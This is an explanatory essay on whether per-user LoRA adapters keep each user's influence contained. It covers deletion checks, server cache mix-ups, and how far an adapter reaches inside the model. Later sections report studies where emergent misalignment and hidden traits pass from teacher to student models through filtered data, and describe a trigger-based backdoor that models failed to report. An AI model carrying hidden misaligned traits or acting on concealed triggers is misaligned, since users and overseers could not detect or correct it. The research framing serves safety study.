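# Separate weights and separate effects in per-user adapters for language models

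## What a per-user adapter is, and two things "isolated" can mean

A per-user adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a shared language model, called the base model, for one person. A provider trains the adapter on that person's writing, ratings or past conversations, stores it as a separate file, and loads it only when that person sends a request. The base model stays the same for everyone. The aim is an assistant that learns its user's style, preferences and perhaps values, without the expense of a whole model for each user.

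People who propose such systems often call each user's adapter isolated. This can mean that one user's data never changes the weights that serve other people, or that what a user teaches the assistant about one subject doesn't affect how it behaves on others. A provider can ensure the first through how it trains and stores the adapter files, but the second needs separate evidence from the assistant's behaviour.

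### How a language model computes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model) and sends that vector through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in the philosophy paper *Where is the Mind?* that the same weights apply once per token, so a sequence of 11 tokens takes 11 forward passes. A page-long answer takes hundreds of passes.

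Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes a small update and adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and other layers rework the vector at a single position. Directions in the residual stream appear to carry meaning. According to Beckmann and Butlin, a vector's position along a given direction reflects how prominent some feature is at that point in the text. Because every layer works on the same vector, later layers can use whatever an earlier one added.

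The weights are the numbers inside the layers, and most of them are in large matrices. During training, a procedure called an optimiser measures how far the model's predictions were from the desired text, calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller, more specific set of examples. If it changes every weight, the result is a second model as large as the first. Freezing the base model means the optimiser leaves the original weights unchanged and updates only some newly added ones.

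### Low-rank adaptation

The usual way to add those weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Take one weight matrix in the base model, W0. It turns an input vector x into an output h = W0x. LoRA puts a second path beside it:

h = W0x + BAx

Here A and B are thin matrices, and the dimension they share is the rank. Suppose W0 is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8. A reduces the 4,096 numbers of x to 8, and B expands those 8 back into 4,096, which are added to the base model's output. W0 holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The rank also limits the adapter to responding to at most eight independent directions in its input and writing to at most eight in its output, but it doesn't limit the size of the change along those directions.

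Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model at first. Any later difference comes from training.

Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, using rank 4. This shrank the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with about 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An operator can also swap adapters on a running machine while the base model stays in memory. Hu and colleagues had in mind tasks such as summarising conversations or writing database queries, but an operator could use the same method to train an adapter for each customer.

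### One adapter for each user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe a scheme called One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. They first fine-tuned an open model, Llama-2-7B, on a task with data from a pool of other users and merged the result into the base model. Then they froze the merged model and trained a separate adapter on each target user's history. Such an adapter typically has under 1% as many parameters as the base model.

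Their tests covered seven tasks, including tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines, and for each task they held back the 100 most active users. On film tagging, accuracy rose from 47.8% without personalisation to 60.0% with the user's adapter. A simpler method, retrieving four items from the user's history and pasting them into the prompt, did slightly better on its own, at 62.2%, and the two methods together reached 64.5%.

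In an experiment that bears more directly on containment, Tan and colleagues cut each user's history down to the 100 items least similar to the question at hand. On a task about identifying citations, the retrieval method (with one retrieved item) dropped from 65.9% to 62.6%, below the unpersonalised model, while the adapter alone stayed at 68.3%. They reasonably count this as a strength, since a good adapter should cope with questions unlike the ones it was trained on. But the same ability to carry over to unfamiliar questions could also spread unwanted effects. The experiment doesn't show how far such effects would spread, because the study mostly gave each user a single task, a limitation they acknowledge, and didn't test the film-tagging adapters on unrelated requests such as medical questions.

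Providers have practical reasons to like the approach. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) keeps user gradients out of the shared weights by construction. It stores everything personal in a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes per user, so removing a user means deleting that folder. Adapters can also be served with little extra computation. *S-LoRA* (2023) is designed to serve thousands of adapters from a single machine by sharing the heavy base-model computation among requests and computing the small adapter terms separately. *LoRA Adapters*, part of the documentation for the widely used serving program vLLM, describes per-request adapters as having "minimal overhead". And if users own their adapters and train them without handing over a history to be searched, the provider has less user data to hold.

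Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, consider separate training runs impractical for systems with millions of users. They instead train one network that produces an adapter directly from a user's profile, and report that it is 33 times faster at deployment than OPPU. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, add that a full adapter per user takes up too much storage and tends to overfit when a user has written little. They train a shared adapter on everyone's data and keep only a small part specific to each user, which cuts the parameters per user by over 95%.

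Both newer methods rely on shared components shaped by many users' data. The first stage of OPPU did too, using data from the users in its training pool. A small personal file is therefore not enough to show that all personal data stayed in personal files.

A per-user adapter stores information learned from the user's history in weights, so it can affect the model's output even when the prompt contains nothing about the user. Personalisation through prompts and memory puts text about the user in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a separate approach.

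The large assistants whose providers describe their methods seem to personalize answers through the model's input. According to OpenAI's help page on chat history, relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", much as custom instructions are. Its companion page on memory describes saved details that are stored apart from the chats and that users can delete one by one. Google's Personal Intelligence feature for Gemini connects information from apps such as Gmail and Photos to tailor answers. According to Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, its models "don't train directly on" a user's inbox or photo library, though they do train on some limited information. Another OpenAI help page says the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user leaves a setting on. That is training of a shared model, roughly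 the reverse of a per-user adapter. None of these sources describes weights trained for one person. On this evidence, no large assistant is known to use per-user weights in 2026, but two companies' accounts of their own products can't rule it out elsewhere.

### A landlord's adapter

Suppose a landlord has spent years writing with contempt about immigrants from one country. His provider trains an adapter on those writings because he wants the assistant to share his outlook when he asks about immigration. It is debatable whether any provider should offer this. He then asks the assistant what a rash on his daughter's arm might be, how much notice he must give a tenant, and how to write a script that sorts rental applications.

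The target prompts are the ones whose answers the personalisation is meant to change, in this case his requests for opinions on immigration. They don't include his prompts about the rash, the notice period or the script.

**Parameter isolation** means that no user's data changes weights that serve anyone else. It holds here if training on the landlord's writings changed only his adapter. His neighbour, who uses the same service, then gets answers from the base model and the neighbour's own adapter.

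**Behavioural isolation** means that a user's adapter changes the model's behaviour only where it was meant to. It holds if the landlord's medical, legal and coding answers are as good and as fair with his adapter loaded as without it. Any change outside the target prompts is spillover. It could be obvious, such as an insult in the middle of a legal answer, or something he might never notice, such as a script that gives certain surnames a low score.

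One way to measure the change is KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P/Q), measured in nats, where P is the token's next-token probability with the adapter loaded and Q is its probability under the base model. It is zero when the two distributions match. If the base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each and the adapter shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 nats.

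Unlike parameter isolation, behavioural isolation depends on which prompts count as target prompts. If the tenant comes from the country that the landlord despises, for example, the provider has to decide whether the question about notice counts as a question about immigration. Until the provider has decided cases like this, nobody can test its claim of behavioural isolation.

The landlord's case also involves three boundaries, which a promise of isolation can easily blur:

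- *Between users.* The neighbour should not receive the landlord's views. Parameter isolation protects this boundary, provided that the service also loads the right adapter for the right person.
- *Between the target prompts and everything else the same user asks.* The landlord's daughter should get sound medical advice. This is the business of behavioural isolation, and separate files do nothing to enforce it.
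- *Between the user and third parties.* Tenants and applicants bear the consequences of what the assistant writes for him, although they never chose the adapter and may not know that it exists.

Neither kind of isolation fully protects third parties. The landlord's request for a leaflet about his immigrant tenants is a target prompt, so an adapter that works exactly as intended can still hurt them. Tan and colleagues warn in the OPPU paper that biased personal data could lead to "unfair or prejudiced responses". Deletion doesn't help much either. Removing the landlord's folder stops future answers from drawing on it, but doesn't reverse the rejections his script has already produced.

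### The argument from separate weights to separate effects

The doubt about containment rests on two further ideas. A persona is the stable character, with its traits and values, that a model's answers express across topics. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, for instance on insecure computer code. With these in hand, the argument runs as follows:

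1. Each user's weights are separate: training on one user's data changes only that user's adapter.
2. A loaded adapter acts on every forward pass, whatever the subject of the request.
3. Training on a narrow subject can move general traits of the model, its persona included.
4. So separate weights do not imply separate effects.

Premise 1 is the provider's own claim, accepted here for the sake of argument. The check on the weights tests this claim by establishing which parameters training could change and which files a request loads. Passing the check would settle the question about the landlord and his neighbour, but not the one about the daughter's rash.

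The check on the adapter's reach tests premise 2. The premise looks safe for an ordinary adapter, because the LoRA formula includes the term BAx for every input x, whatever the topic. How much the term matters is still open, since an adapter can contribute almost nothing to an answer if A maps the inputs from a coding question to values near zero. Text from a memory feature can also influence an unrelated answer once it is in the prompt, but the user can read the offending line and delete it, which isn't possible with an adapter.

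The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the persona check tests by comparing the model's traits with the adapter loaded and unloaded. In the landlord's case, training on his contempt might make the assistant's character more contemptuous or careless in general, and the change could then show up in a legal letter that has nothing to do with immigration. If training had only taught the assistant what to write about one country, premise 3 would be false in his case, and simply having the adapter loaded would be fairly harmless.

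The conclusion is only that separate weights do not guarantee separate effects, and one clear counterexample would establish this. It does not follow that every adapter spills over, or that the typical one does so noticeably. The landlord is also an extreme case. Most people's histories are full of recipes, work emails and film ratings, and the check on ordinary personal data measures how much spillover such material produces.

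## Checking that the weights are separate, and what that proves

The landlord's views are sure to stay out of his neighbour's answers only if training on the landlord's writings changed no shared weights. A provider can check this directly by listing the parameters that the optimiser could change and computing a digital fingerprint of the base model's file before and after training. If the fingerprints match, no weight in that file has changed.

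Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft AI built the Separable Expert Architecture. It is a useful example because they state exactly what they claim about separation and publish the numbers from their tests.

### The deletable folder

The system has three layers. At the bottom is a frozen base model. Above it are four shared LoRA adapters, called experts, for security, code, data and general questions. The team trained the experts on curated datasets for each subject, not on users' conversations. The top layer is the user's own folder, which holds three things:

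- *A routing bias.* This is a list of four numbers, one per expert. A classifier estimates how far a request belongs to each subject, and the bias shifts that estimate towards the subjects the user usually asks about.
- *Steering vectors.* The system adds these fixed vectors to the residual stream at layers 12, 16 and 20 to adjust style, for example how formal or wordy the answers are.
- *A personal adapter.* This is a LoRA adapter of rank 4 that learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

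The system must always keep all user-specific information in the user's folder and none in the base model or experts. If this invariant holds, removing the folder is both necessary and sufficient to remove the user's data from the running system. To maintain it, the optimiser updates only the personal adapter's weights during a user's training. The folder still depends on the shared model, so a provider that replaces the base model has to retrain every personal adapter.

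### The deletion check

When a user asks for deletion, the system first answers some general prompts without loading the folder. It compares these answers with stored ones from the base model and experts alone. It then overwrites the folder with zeros and logs the event.

The comparison uses KL divergence, though not on the model's next-token probabilities. The check counts how often each token appears in the generated texts and compares those frequencies. The software picks tokens partly at random, so two answers from the same model to the same prompt will differ too. Schneider and colleagues therefore measured the divergence among repeated unpersonalised answers and used it as a noise floor, σ. The check passes if

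KL divergence ≤ max(2σ, 0.15 nats)

In their data σ was about 0.15 nats throughout, so the working limit was about 0.30 and the fixed minimum never came into play.

Tests of the system used two base models, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They covered four invented users (a security expert, a casual coder, a data analyst and a general user) and 20 prompts, five per subject. Repeated runs gave 476 comparisons for Phi and 490 for Llama.

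| Measurement | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence, folder not loaded | 0.217 nats | 0.212 nats |
| Checks passed with a limit of 1σ | 24% | 17% |
| Checks passed with a limit of 2σ (the one used) | 82% | 89% |
| Checks passed with a limit of 2.5σ | 93% | 98% |
| Cross-user contamination | 0.009 | 0.049 |

Contamination here means how much more alike two users' outputs are than their shared base model and experts would explain. The low values are encouraging, but each invented user had a different subject, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this is the easiest possible setting for the test.

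Between 11% and 18% of the deletion checks failed, although the system promises complete deletion. Schneider and colleagues argue that the guarantee comes from the system's structure and that the check only confirms it. With the folder unloaded, the same code runs on the same weights as in the baseline, so they attribute the failures to random variation in the generated text.

The reply is sound as far as deletion goes. It also means that the pass rates add little, because a result that depends mostly on sampling noise is weak evidence for or against deletion. Matching fingerprints of the shared files would be stronger evidence. So would comparing next-token probabilities on a fixed text, which involves no random sampling and should give a divergence of zero, apart from rounding.

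Schneider and colleagues also cite the lack of an ambiguous group between passes (0 to 0.30 nats) and failures (0.30 to 0.94 nats) as evidence against partial leakage. But the two ranges meet at 0.30 because that is the limit for passing, and they would do so however the scores were distributed. Raising the limit to 2.5σ, or about 0.375 nats, increased Phi's pass rate by 11 percentage points, so a fair number of scores lay just above the original limit.

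The mean divergence of about 0.21 nats is harder to explain because it is above the noise floor. If unloading the folder restores the baseline exactly, the divergence should be about the same as between any other pair of unpersonalised answers. Perhaps the stored baseline answers came from slightly different conditions. Leftover user influence seems less likely, since the folder wasn't loaded, but this check can't distinguish the two explanations.

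The conditions the team tested matter more for the landlord's daughter. The deletion check measures the system without the user's folder loaded, and the contamination score measures one user's influence on another. Behavioural isolation is about how the personalised assistant behaves on unrelated prompts, which neither test measures.

The team did collect some answers with the folder loaded. They compared the wording of these answers with that of the unpersonalised ones, using a similarity score from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). The scores averaged 0.24 for Phi and 0.32 for Llama, and the team counted low similarity as a sign of successful personalisation. The averages don't separate prompts in the user's own field from the rest, so a change in the security expert's answers about databases would also count as a success. The paper reports no KL divergence with the folder loaded.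 The landlord's folder could pass both tests even if loading it made the advice about his daughter's rash worse.

### The benefits of separate weights

Separate weights solve some difficult problems, most importantly deletion. When many users' data has shaped the same weights, nobody can identify the part that came from one person. The dependable remedy is to retrain without that person's data, which is very expensive for a large model, and the approximate methods offer no formal guarantee of removal. If each user's weights are stored in a separate folder, the provider only has to delete the files in that folder.

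The provider can also undo a bad update. If Tuesday's training run made the landlord's assistant worse, restoring Monday's adapter fixes it without affecting other customers, whereas rolling back a shared model would undo everyone's updates.

A separate adapter also makes it easier to find the cause of a bad answer. An engineer can run the same prompt with and without the adapter, keep everything else fixed, and attribute any difference to the adapter. Any test for spillover needs this comparison. Parameter isolation therefore makes behavioural isolation much easier to test, but does not produce it.

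Finally, no user's training affects another user, so someone who trains on hateful or deliberately corrupted text spoils only his own adapter. Schneider and colleagues add that a provider can publish the shared parts or give them to an auditor without exposing user data.

The design creates a security risk because it gathers a user's preferences and habits into one small, portable folder. A thief who copies the folder may be able to use it with a public copy of the same base model. Schneider and colleagues treat encryption and access controls as requirements for deployment.

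### Adapters built from other people's data

All these benefits depend on the shared parts being free of user data, but in many personalisation methods they aren't. OPPU and PLUME, for example, begin with a shared stage that uses many people's histories. Tan and colleagues kept their test users out of OPPU's shared stage, but a commercial service would probably have no test group to set aside, so its customers' histories would end up in the base model everyone uses.

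Other methods reuse parts of individual adapters. *Per-Pcs*, the method in *Personalized Pieces* (2024), treats the low-rank update at each layer as a separate piece. Users who already have adapters contribute pieces to a common pool, and the system chooses pieces for a new user by comparing them with that person's history. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, this takes no additional training. The new user's adapter therefore consists of weights trained on other people's data.

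*MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and merges whole adapters. It sorts users into clusters by the content of their histories, picks the most active user in each cluster as an "anchor", and trains one adapter per anchor. For a new user, the system finds the two most similar anchors and adds their adapters together in proportion to their similarity. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the adapters get weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The system then merges this mixture into the base weights and trains a small private adapter on top.

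Suppose the landlord writes more than anyone else in a cluster of people who let property, so his adapter becomes the anchor. A second landlord, who shares his interest in boilers and leases but not his contempt for immigrants, could then get more than half of her starting adapter from his. Her private adapter is still a separate file, but it sits on top of weights that his writing shaped. If he later asks for deletion, the provider has to find and rebuild every model that includes his adapter.

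There is a good practical reason to share weights between users, which is that their adapters have much in common. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, looked for common output directions in one group of users' adapters and measured how much of other users' adapters those directions could account for. On four tasks, 32 directions captured between 54% and 68% of the adapters' energy (the sum of their squared weights), compared with 0.78% for 32 random directions.

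They then built LINEUP, which learns a bank of shared factors from one set of users and fits only eight numbers for each new user. The OPPU adapters in their comparison had 4.19 million parameters per user. LINEUP beat the competing methods on all 12 measures across six tasks.

In LINEUP, a new user's data changes only eight numbers, which are easy to delete. The people whose histories trained the factor bank can't be removed as easily, because their data still influences weights that serve everyone. A provider could therefore truthfully promise parameter isolation to customers who join after the bank is complete, but not to those whose data trained it.

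Even the Separable Expert Architecture could lose its clean separation if its shared experts were updated from users' interactions, as Schneider and colleagues suggest. They propose doing this with differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one person's data. That statistical guarantee is weaker than the current one, which is that user data never reaches the experts.

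### Mistakes on the server

A service can train and store its adapters correctly and still mix users up when it answers requests. The simplest error is loading the wrong adapter. A provider can test for this by creating dummy users whose adapters produce different code words, sending their requests in a mixed stream, and checking that each user gets the right word back.

Small errors of this kind do occur in serving software. A bug report by pokerfaceSad, *Wrong lora mapping during prompt logprobs computing*, describes one in vLLM, which could apply the wrong adapter mapping when it calculated the probabilities of the tokens in a prompt. The report doesn't say that anyone received another user's answers. But an auditor might use those probabilities to calculate KL divergence, so a fault like this could spoil a containment test.

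Cached computations are a less obvious risk. The model's attention layers compute two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. Servers store these vectors in a key-value (KV) cache. If many requests begin with the same text, such as a provider's standard instructions, the server can compute the vectors for that text once and reuse them.

This shortcut can go wrong with adapters, because an adapter may change the keys and values. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) points out that the same opening text can give different cached vectors under different adapters. If the server computed the opening's vectors with the landlord's adapter and reused them for his neighbour, her answer would depend partly on his weights, even though the server had loaded her own adapter.

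By default, vLLM prevents this by including the adapter's identity in the label of each cached block, according to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025). This covers the cache on the machine itself, but large services may also keep cached blocks in an external store. According to *Preserving Provenance*, separation in the local cache doesn't guarantee separation in that store.

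Separate caches take up a lot of memory, which gives providers a reason to relax the rule. *ForkKV* (2026) describes systems where many adapters work on the same long documents, so the server has to store a copy of the cache for each adapter. The copies soon fill the graphics processor's memory and slow the system down. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies how answer quality changes when a server deliberately reuses one cached opening across different adapters.

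Whether reusing a cache breaks isolation depends on which weights produced it. Activated LoRA, a modified kind of adapter, takes effect only from a chosen point in the text. The base model computes the cache for everything before that point, so the server can share that part without passing on any user's training. By contrast, a cache that the landlord's adapter produced could pass on the landlord's training. Someone judging a provider's claim should therefore ask whether the server shares cache blocks and, if so, which weights computed each one.

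### Traits that pass through generated text

A provider that trains its shared model on users' own messages gives up parameter isolation. A more careful provider might discard those messages and keep only the assistant's answers to impersonal requests, such as those for sorting scripts or maths solutions. Even this may not preserve isolation if a user's adapter was loaded when the assistant wrote the answers.

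The reason is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. This copy, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers. When they trained a second copy, the student, on these lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

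Harmful traits passed on as well. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 teacher that showed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. In another test, the student learned from the teacher's worked solutions to school maths problems, after a filter removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls.

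Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any data, its weights don't move against the teacher's step and almost always move partly in the same direction. Per-user adapters fit the starting condition well because each one begins by behaving exactly like the base model. The theorem covers only a single small step, so it doesn't show how much of a trait survives a full training run.

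In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used text much closer to an assistant's ordinary output than lists of numbers are. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful responses on medicine or sport. These teacher models then answered harmless requests on a wide range of subjects, and another model filtered out any answer that still looked misaligned.

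Students that learned from the remaining answers gave misaligned responses 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. When the students learned from the teachers' answers to maths problems instead, the rate was 25.6%, even though they had more than six times as many examples. Askin and colleagues tested the models on medical and sports prompts like those the teachers had learned to misbehave on, so their rates aren't comparable with the 10% that Cloud and colleagues found on neutral questions.

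Askin and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores each token. With this method, the students reached 67.2%. A provider that used personalised models to grade its shared model's answers could therefore pass on traits from the personalised models even if none of their text entered the training data.

Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning worked only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the basic result but finds that its strength varies with the trait, the task and the model, and that Ministral showed essentially no effect.

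Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary for subliminal learning. They worked mainly with very small models of 160 million parameters, and counted a training run as a success if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among the successes. When they differed in both starting weights and training data order, 19% succeeded and the median gain was 0.8 points. When the student was instead trained to match the teacher's full set of token probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

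When a provider uses per-user adapters, the usual condition already holds because the adapters and the shared model have the same base. The results across different models matter if the provider later trains a *new* base model on answers saved from the old one. The risk is probably much smaller in that case, but it may not be zero.

The strength of the effect in a real service is unknown. In the main experiments a student learned from one teacher at a time, whereas a shared model would learn from thousands of users' adapters, most of them harmless, and their influences might partly cancel out. Askin and colleagues found that training with a well-behaved teacher brought misaligned students back almost to normal, which suggests that ordinary users' data could outweigh the landlord's. As Nature Asia notes in its summary of Cloud and colleagues' work, traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic,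 so it isn't clear how well a complex outlook on immigration would transfer.

A provider can't rely on reading the training data to find inherited traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify them from the student's LoRA update, by comparing the update with directions that represent words in the base model. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student often picks up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own, so the provider should test for more than one specific opinion.

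It's simpler to keep all personalised answers out of shared training, which the provider can do by recording whether an adapter was loaded for each saved answer. The same rule should cover assistants that personalise through prompts and memory, since the teacher models' preference for owls came from an instruction in the prompt.

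## Working out how far an adapter reaches in a forward pass

Even if training the landlord's adapter left the shared weights unchanged, the model still adds the LoRA term BAx at every matrix the adapter covers when he asks about the rash on his daughter's arm. How much this matters depends on how large BAx is when the subject is unrelated to immigration. Part of the answer follows from the formula, and the rest comes from measurements of real models.

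### When an adapter does nothing

An adapted matrix outputs W0x + BAx, so the adapter has no effect on an input x exactly when BAx = 0. That happens if Ax = 0 or if B maps a nonzero Ax to zero.

With rank 8 and a width of 4,096, A has eight rows of 4,096 weights each. Multiplying A by x gives eight dot products, one for each row. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is zero when the vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal, so Ax = 0 when x is orthogonal to all eight rows. The rows span a space of at most eight dimensions, called the row space of A. The inputs orthogonal to it form the null space, which has at least 4,088 dimensions.

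B has eight columns, and it can map a nonzero list to zero only if one column is a combination of the others. This is the case before training, when B contains only zeros. After training, eight columns of 4,096 numbers will almost always be independent, so in practice the adapter's output is zero only when A maps the input to zero.

A vector x computed from real text will hardly ever lie in the null space of A, even though that space has 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions, because x would have to satisfy eight equations exactly. The null space therefore gives less protection than it appears to, and it is more useful to measure how close Ax comes to zero.

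### The case for locality

Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki (2025) argue in *LoRAtorio* that inputs unlike an adapter's training data are often nearly orthogonal to A's row space, so Ax is close to zero and the adapter barely changes the output. They work on diffusion models, which turn text into images by removing noise step by step, but the algebra is the same for language models. If this also held for inputs to language models, the landlord's adapter would have almost no effect on a question about a rash.

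If the input is a randomly oriented vector, its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over 4,096 perpendicular directions. A's row space covers eight of them, so the adapter reads on average 8/4,096 of the squared length, or about 0.2%. This corresponds to about 4.4% of the length. These figures don't measure the adapter's output, which can still be large if the weights in A and B are large.

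The images also gave some support for locality. When the prompt described something outside an adapter's training, the composition and theme stayed closer to the base model's, although the style still changed. Other results in the paper count against full locality. With no text prompt, predictions made with an adapter differed from the base model's, most of all for adapters trained on characters and artistic styles. When the team merged every adapter in its collection into one model, including those irrelevant to the prompt, the average score for how well images matched their prompts was 27.2, compared with 33.4 when it merged only the relevant adapters. This test combined many adapters, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single one, but Foteinopoulou and colleagues conclude that even small LoRA weights interfere with prompts outside their training.

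### What real activations have in common

The random-input calculation assumes that no direction is special, and in a language model some are. The vectors for different tokens share a large common component. Write x = μ + z, where μ is the average over many tokens and z is whatever sets this token apart. Then

BAx = BAμ + BAz

and the term BAμ is the same for every token.

For example, in an adapter of rank 1, A is a single row a, B is a single column b, and the adapter adds b multiplied by the number a·x. Suppose a·μ = 5 and a·z varies between −0.5 and 0.5 from token to token. The multiplier then lies between 4.5 and 5.5, so the adapter adds nearly the same vector to a token about a rash as to a token about immigration. If the values of a·z are spread evenly over their range, the shared part accounts for 99.7% of the average squared length of what the adapter adds.

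If a·μ were zero instead, there would be no shared part and the effect would depend entirely on the token. Narrow training pushes an adapter towards the case with a shared part. When every example calls for the same change, adding that change everywhere reduces the error on all of them. The gradient for A also sums contributions from every training token, each in proportion to its own x, so the μ parts accumulate while the z parts partly cancel. And if the training data contains no questions about rashes, training doesn't penalise changes to the answers to them.

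*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured the shared part in 18 language models from seven families, using rank-8 adapters trained on 17 tasks with labelled answers and nine behaviours, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate or repeating the last word of the input. On average, the shared part made up 89% of the squared length of what the adapters added. For the behaviours, this share ranged from 66% to 99% across models. For the tasks, it was above 99% in the earliest layers and fell to between 84% and 92% in the last.

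They also ran a control with random, untrained adapters. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. On the tasks, the change that a trained adapter made to the model's internal vectors had an average similarity of 0.91 with that adapter's own mean change, compared with 0.84 for random adapters. Much of the uniformity therefore comes from the activations themselves, as expected from the argument about μ, and training mainly supplies a useful direction.

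To find out how much of the useful effect comes from the shared part, Gröger and colleagues replaced each adapter's output with its average, one fixed vector per matrix. The adapters kept 85% of their improvement on the tasks and 86% on the behaviours. They also trained "shift adapters", which consist only of one fixed vector per layer. These averaged 74.6% accuracy on the tasks, against 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the base models.

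The part that varies with the input also contributes. With the shared part removed, the adapters still kept 61% of their improvement on the tasks, and they kept even more under two other ways of removing it. On traits such as French or the pirate persona, they kept only 33%. The fixed vector did worst when an adapter had to memorise arbitrary content, keeping 64% of the improvement on a small lookup table and 14% on tables of 500 entries.

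This suggests that an adapter that mostly learns a user's tone or outlook will behave more like a constant push than one that stores many facts about the user's life. That is a guess, because Gröger and colleagues didn't test personal data. They also estimated μ from held-out prompts for the same task or behaviour, so their results don't show how a narrowly trained adapter affects prompts about a distant subject.

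### The same push on a passage about Trafalgar

Wang, Engels and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), which studies how fine-tuned models apply what their training data only implied. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many invented scenarios, none of which labels the option as risky, may then describe itself as a risk-taker. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with rank-64 adapters on its MLP blocks (the layers that transform the vector at each position separately).

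One test compared the vectors that an adapter on one layer added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage, about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet before the battle of Trafalgar. These 40 vectors form 780 pairs, and in almost every pair the cosine similarity had an absolute value close to 1.

The adapter's output vectors therefore lay along a single line in both texts. The result doesn't show that the vectors had the same length and, because Wang and colleagues reported absolute values, it doesn't show that they all pointed the same way along that line. The adapter could have added shorter vectors in the Trafalgar passage than in the training example.

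They then replaced the adapter with a steering vector. Vectors averaged from the adapter's own output reproduced part of its effect, but their results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better on three kinds of task: choosing between risky and safe options, identifying a city from its distances to other cities, and describing a mathematical function from examples of its output. But in the city and function tasks they added the vector only at the tokens of a code name, so these results don't show that adding the same vector at every token would work. One of the vectors for cautious behaviour was closest to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and to the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

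The evidence covers only four kinds of task in one model, and most of the analysis concerns adapters on a single layer. Adapters on all layers scored close to zero on the city and function tests. Gröger and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their adapters covered every layer.

In the fourth task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, which is called a backdoor. Adapters and steering vectors both handled new examples of the same kind almost perfectly. But neither led the model to report that it had a backdoor, and both scored below the untouched model on that test. Because the training didn't generalise to self-report, this task provides no evidence about whether a constant vector would explain such generalisation.

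In the failed task, the team added the steering vector at the final token whether or not the trigger was present, but the model took risks only when it was. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changed which earlier tokens the attention layers drew on. Adding the same vector every time can therefore produce conditional behaviour. The landlord's adapter might add the same vector on every subject but change the answer only when a foreign surname appears in the prompt. A tester whose medical and legal questions contained no such names would find nothing wrong.

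### Traces on ordinary web text

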